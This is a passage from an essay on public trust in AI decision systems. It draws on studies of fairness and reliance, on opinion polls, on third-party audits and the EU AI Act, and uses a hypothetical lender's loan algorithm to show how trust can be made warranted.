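People who think a system is fair usually trust it more, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of both perceived fairness and trust in AI systems that allocate resources. Both can therefore rise because people got what they wanted. Trust may also affect perceived fairness. Lindermayr and colleagues expect trust in the institution behind a system to shape how fair people think the system is, but they haven't tested this yet.

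Trust can also differ between decision-makers that people consider equally fair. In a master's thesis by Leon Jung, 336 people rated the procedures of an algorithm and a human decision-maker about equally fair but trusted the algorithm more. People who gave higher ratings for procedural fairness still reported more trust.

Experiments that vary the bias itself give better evidence. Petzel and Sowerby found that Black Americans and women trusted chatbots more after seeing unbiased salary advice than after biased advice, but the participants could see the bias directly.

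In *Trust in Fair Algorithms* (2024), Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues tested whether a model's fairness affects how closely people follow its predictions. In their pilot experiment, 103 people estimated the chance that each of ten people from US census data had a job. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a prediction from either a "fair" or an "unfair" model, along with a chart of the model's accuracy for men and women, and could revise their answer. Finally, they learned the person's gender and could revise their answer again.

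The researchers measured the weight participants put on the model's advice as how far they moved toward its prediction, divided by the distance between that prediction and their initial estimate. Someone who goes from 40% to 60% when the model predicts 80% has put a weight of 0.5 on its advice.

| Average weight on advice | Fair model | Unfair model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the person's gender | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.061 |
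| After learning the person's gender | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.052 |

Neither difference reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, and regressions showed no significant effect of fairness on reliance. The models were also similarly accurate. The fair one was right about 79% of the time for both men and women, and the unfair one 82% for men and 79% for women. Because the unfair model was at least as accurate for both groups, a participant who only wanted correct answers had a slight reason to prefer it. If people do follow the fair model more, they may be giving up some accuracy for equality.

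The team planned a much larger experiment, and Cerrato has since worked on Lindermayr and colleagues' framework.

If perceived fairness raises trust, a lender could gain trust just by sending warmer letters, while still refusing loans to the same reliable payers. Its error rates would not warrant the added trust, and people who trusted it more would have less reason to ask for an audit.

### Why stated trust and behaviour differ

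Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They conclude that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people do this. People can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and others may rely on a system they don't trust.

Suppose two loan officers each judge 100 applicants before seeing the system's recommendations. Each officer disagrees with the system on 30 applicants. The system is right in 20 of these cases, and the officer is right in the other 10.

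| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the system's correct advice | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Keeps her own correct judgment | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in the 30 disagreements | 20 | 23 |

Both officers might rate their trust in the system at 6 out of 7, but the first just obeys it. Counting how often they change their minds wouldn't be enough either, because the changes may not be improvements. The two rows in the table that separate good changes from bad ones correspond to relative AI reliance, which ten of the 22 studies measured, and relative self-reliance, which nine measured.

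The lender should calculate both measures separately for each group of applicants. Suppose the two correct judgments that the second officer abandoned were both about reliable payers in group B. Her reliance on the system would look good on average but would still widen the gap between groups.

These studies are a limited guide to real workplaces. Twenty of them used novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. They also concern people who receive advice, whereas a loan applicant receives a decision. Her behaviour is harder to interpret, because continuing to use a lender is weak evidence that she finds it fair.

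### What polls about AI measure

National polls record stated trust on a much larger scale. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In Pew's yearly figures, the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021. Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

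Trust in AI varies greatly between countries. *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* (Staunstrup, 2026) cites the Edelman Trust Barometer's finding that 32% of people trust AI in the United States, 36% in Britain and 39% in Germany, and gives figures for China of 72% to 87%, depending on the survey.

Polls also show negative views of AI companies and their executives. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the big AI companies. Staunstrup describes a CNBC poll in which most Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust nine leading AI executives to act responsibly.

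None of these figures shows whether the trust is well placed. O'Neill makes this point about polls on professions, noting that someone can have little trust in bank managers in general but good reasons to trust one particular manager a lot. Similarly, a difference of 33 points or more in public opinion doesn't establish whether AI systems in China deserve more trust than those in Germany.

Polls also prompted a set of policy proposals on fairness. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) cites Pew's June 2025 survey, in which 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. It attributes a "crisis of public trust" to harms such as biased healthcare and lending algorithms. The launch post, *Americans Would Trust AI More If Fairness Was Guaranteed* (2026), also links to another Pew survey and one by Edelman.

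The prediction in that title may be true, but the June 2025 question can't support it because it measured concern and excitement, not fairness or trust. Someone afraid of losing her job could give the same answer as someone worried about discrimination. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) highlights fear for jobs in Pew's latest survey.

The Federation argues more convincingly that people won't trust abstract statements about fairness, so governments need to turn them into purchasing rules, safeguards and remedies. One of its proposals would give decision subjects formal representatives in the governance of high-stakes systems. If those representatives could get a system changed, any resulting trust would be more likely to be warranted.

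### Telling people about an audit

An applicant can't see the disparity in how an AI system treats different groups, but an audit can make her trust depend on it. She doesn't need to understand false positive rates for that trust to be warranted, provided the auditor would have failed a system with a larger disparity and she would have found out.

Whether people respond to such news is less clear. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that summarise an AI system's performance. Most comments on trust in the labels were positive, and interviewees liked the idea of an unbiased third party issuing them, but some feared that technical metrics would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites research in which outsiders and the public didn't see companies' internal audits as credible or independent. These findings are evidence of what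 people prefer, but an experiment that described the same audit to everyone and varied only the auditor would show how much the auditor's independence affects their trust.

Calling an AI system "trustworthy" can improve how people see it, even if no one has audited it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in vehicles. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change how people judged specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. The technology was the same in both cases, so a deployer that advertises "trustworthy AI" may gain some trust it hasn't earned.

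Independence matters even if people don't notice it, because it affects how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 60% chance that the lender's gap is within its 5-point limit, and then learns that the system passed an audit.

| | Independent auditor | Auditor who wants to please the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Passes systems within the limit | 95% | 98% |
| Passes systems over the limit | 20% | 90% |
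| Chance that a system that passed is within the limit | 88% | 62% |

O'Neill jokes that a manager's idea of a good auditor is one who "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". A pass from such an auditor is almost no evidence that an AI system is fair.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope, and faces few consequences afterwards. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that audits contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

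*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification based on outcomes, so that buyers and regulators can compare systems without studying each company's internal procedures. Certifiers would still need protection from the companies that pay them.

### When the law calls acceptable risk trustworthy

The European Union's AI Act aims to promote trustworthy AI, largely by requiring checks before high-risk systems go on the market. Laux and colleagues object that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were "acceptable". Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, and the proposal left much of that judgment to developers and technical experts. For many high-risk systems, developers could either check their own systems or hire an outside auditor. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none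 for the people an AI system makes decisions about.

The lender's 5-point limit allows the system to wrongly refuse up to 35 more of group B's 700 reliable payers than it would at group A's error rate. An engineer can measure whether the system stays within the limit, but has no special authority to decide that group B should accept those refusals. An applicant who sees an official mark may think the lender has promised something stricter, in which case she is relying on a contract that nobody checked.

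Laux and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness needs continuing checks and accountability, so a regulator can't establish it permanently before launch. Amsterdam's welfare model supports this argument, since its measured bias reversed when the city ran it on new applicants. Laux and colleagues want regulation to give the public more say, and The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) contrasts this approach with the proposed Act's reliance on experts.

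*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more favourably. People can't inspect AI systems themselves, so they need simple signs of trustworthiness, such as the CE mark that high-risk systems must carry. Regulators oversee the certification behind the mark.

People do need such signs, but this only partly answers the objection. A mark can show that someone has judged a system acceptable, but it can't make that judgment legitimate. It supports warranted trust only if developers' checks reliably catch bad systems and regulators withdraw the mark from systems that get worse.

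### Evidence that applicants can use

A system can also become fairer without gaining trust. If the lender cuts its gap from 10 points to 3 and explains this in a 60-page technical audit, few applicants will learn anything from it. Some reliable payers in group B may never apply because they still expect unfair treatment.

O'Neill observes that Britain spent decades tightening the accountability of its institutions while polls reported declining trust. Scandals and incompetence may explain some of this, but she also blames information that the public can't use, such as consent forms that patients sign but can't understand. Simplifying information creates another problem, because a school league table that adds up exam passes counts grades in every subject as equivalent. A hiring tool's impact ratio has a similar problem, since it is easy to read but leaves out error rates.

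Applicants without statistical training can still ask who chose and paid the auditor, and whether that auditor ever fails a system. If 60 of every 100 systems are within the limit, the independent auditor in the table above would fail about 35 of the 100, and the auditor who wants to please the lender would fail about five. But if companies can hide bad results, even an independent auditor may appear to fail few systems, so auditors should publish how many audits they started as well as how many systems passed.

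Working appeals are also useful evidence. In her essay *A Point of View*, O'Neill gives the example of a shop that shows confidence in its goods by taking back unwanted purchases, no questions asked. The lender could similarly promise £100 to anyone whose refusal it overturns. It wrongly refused 220 people in its original trial, so the promise could have cost it £22,000, while a lender with half as many errors would risk only £11,000. Because the promise costs a more accurate lender less, it is better evidence than a slogan. But it doesn't show how the errors are divided between groups, and it is worthless if appealing is too difficult.

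The lender can also publish its failures. It might report that Ash had misread seasonal workers' incomes and that, after reassessing 300 refusals, the lender had reversed 40. Some readers would trust the lender less, and they might be right to. But the report would also show that someone was looking for faults and that the lender made a correction after finding one. Applicants can't learn this from a lender that reports only passes.

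A loan applicant still has to take some of the lender's evidence on trust, since the lender could invent the figures and the auditor could miss the lie. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill accepts that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. Several independent sources make deception harder, because a lender that wants to hide a fault must mislead its auditor, the people who hear appeals and the applicants who compare their letters.
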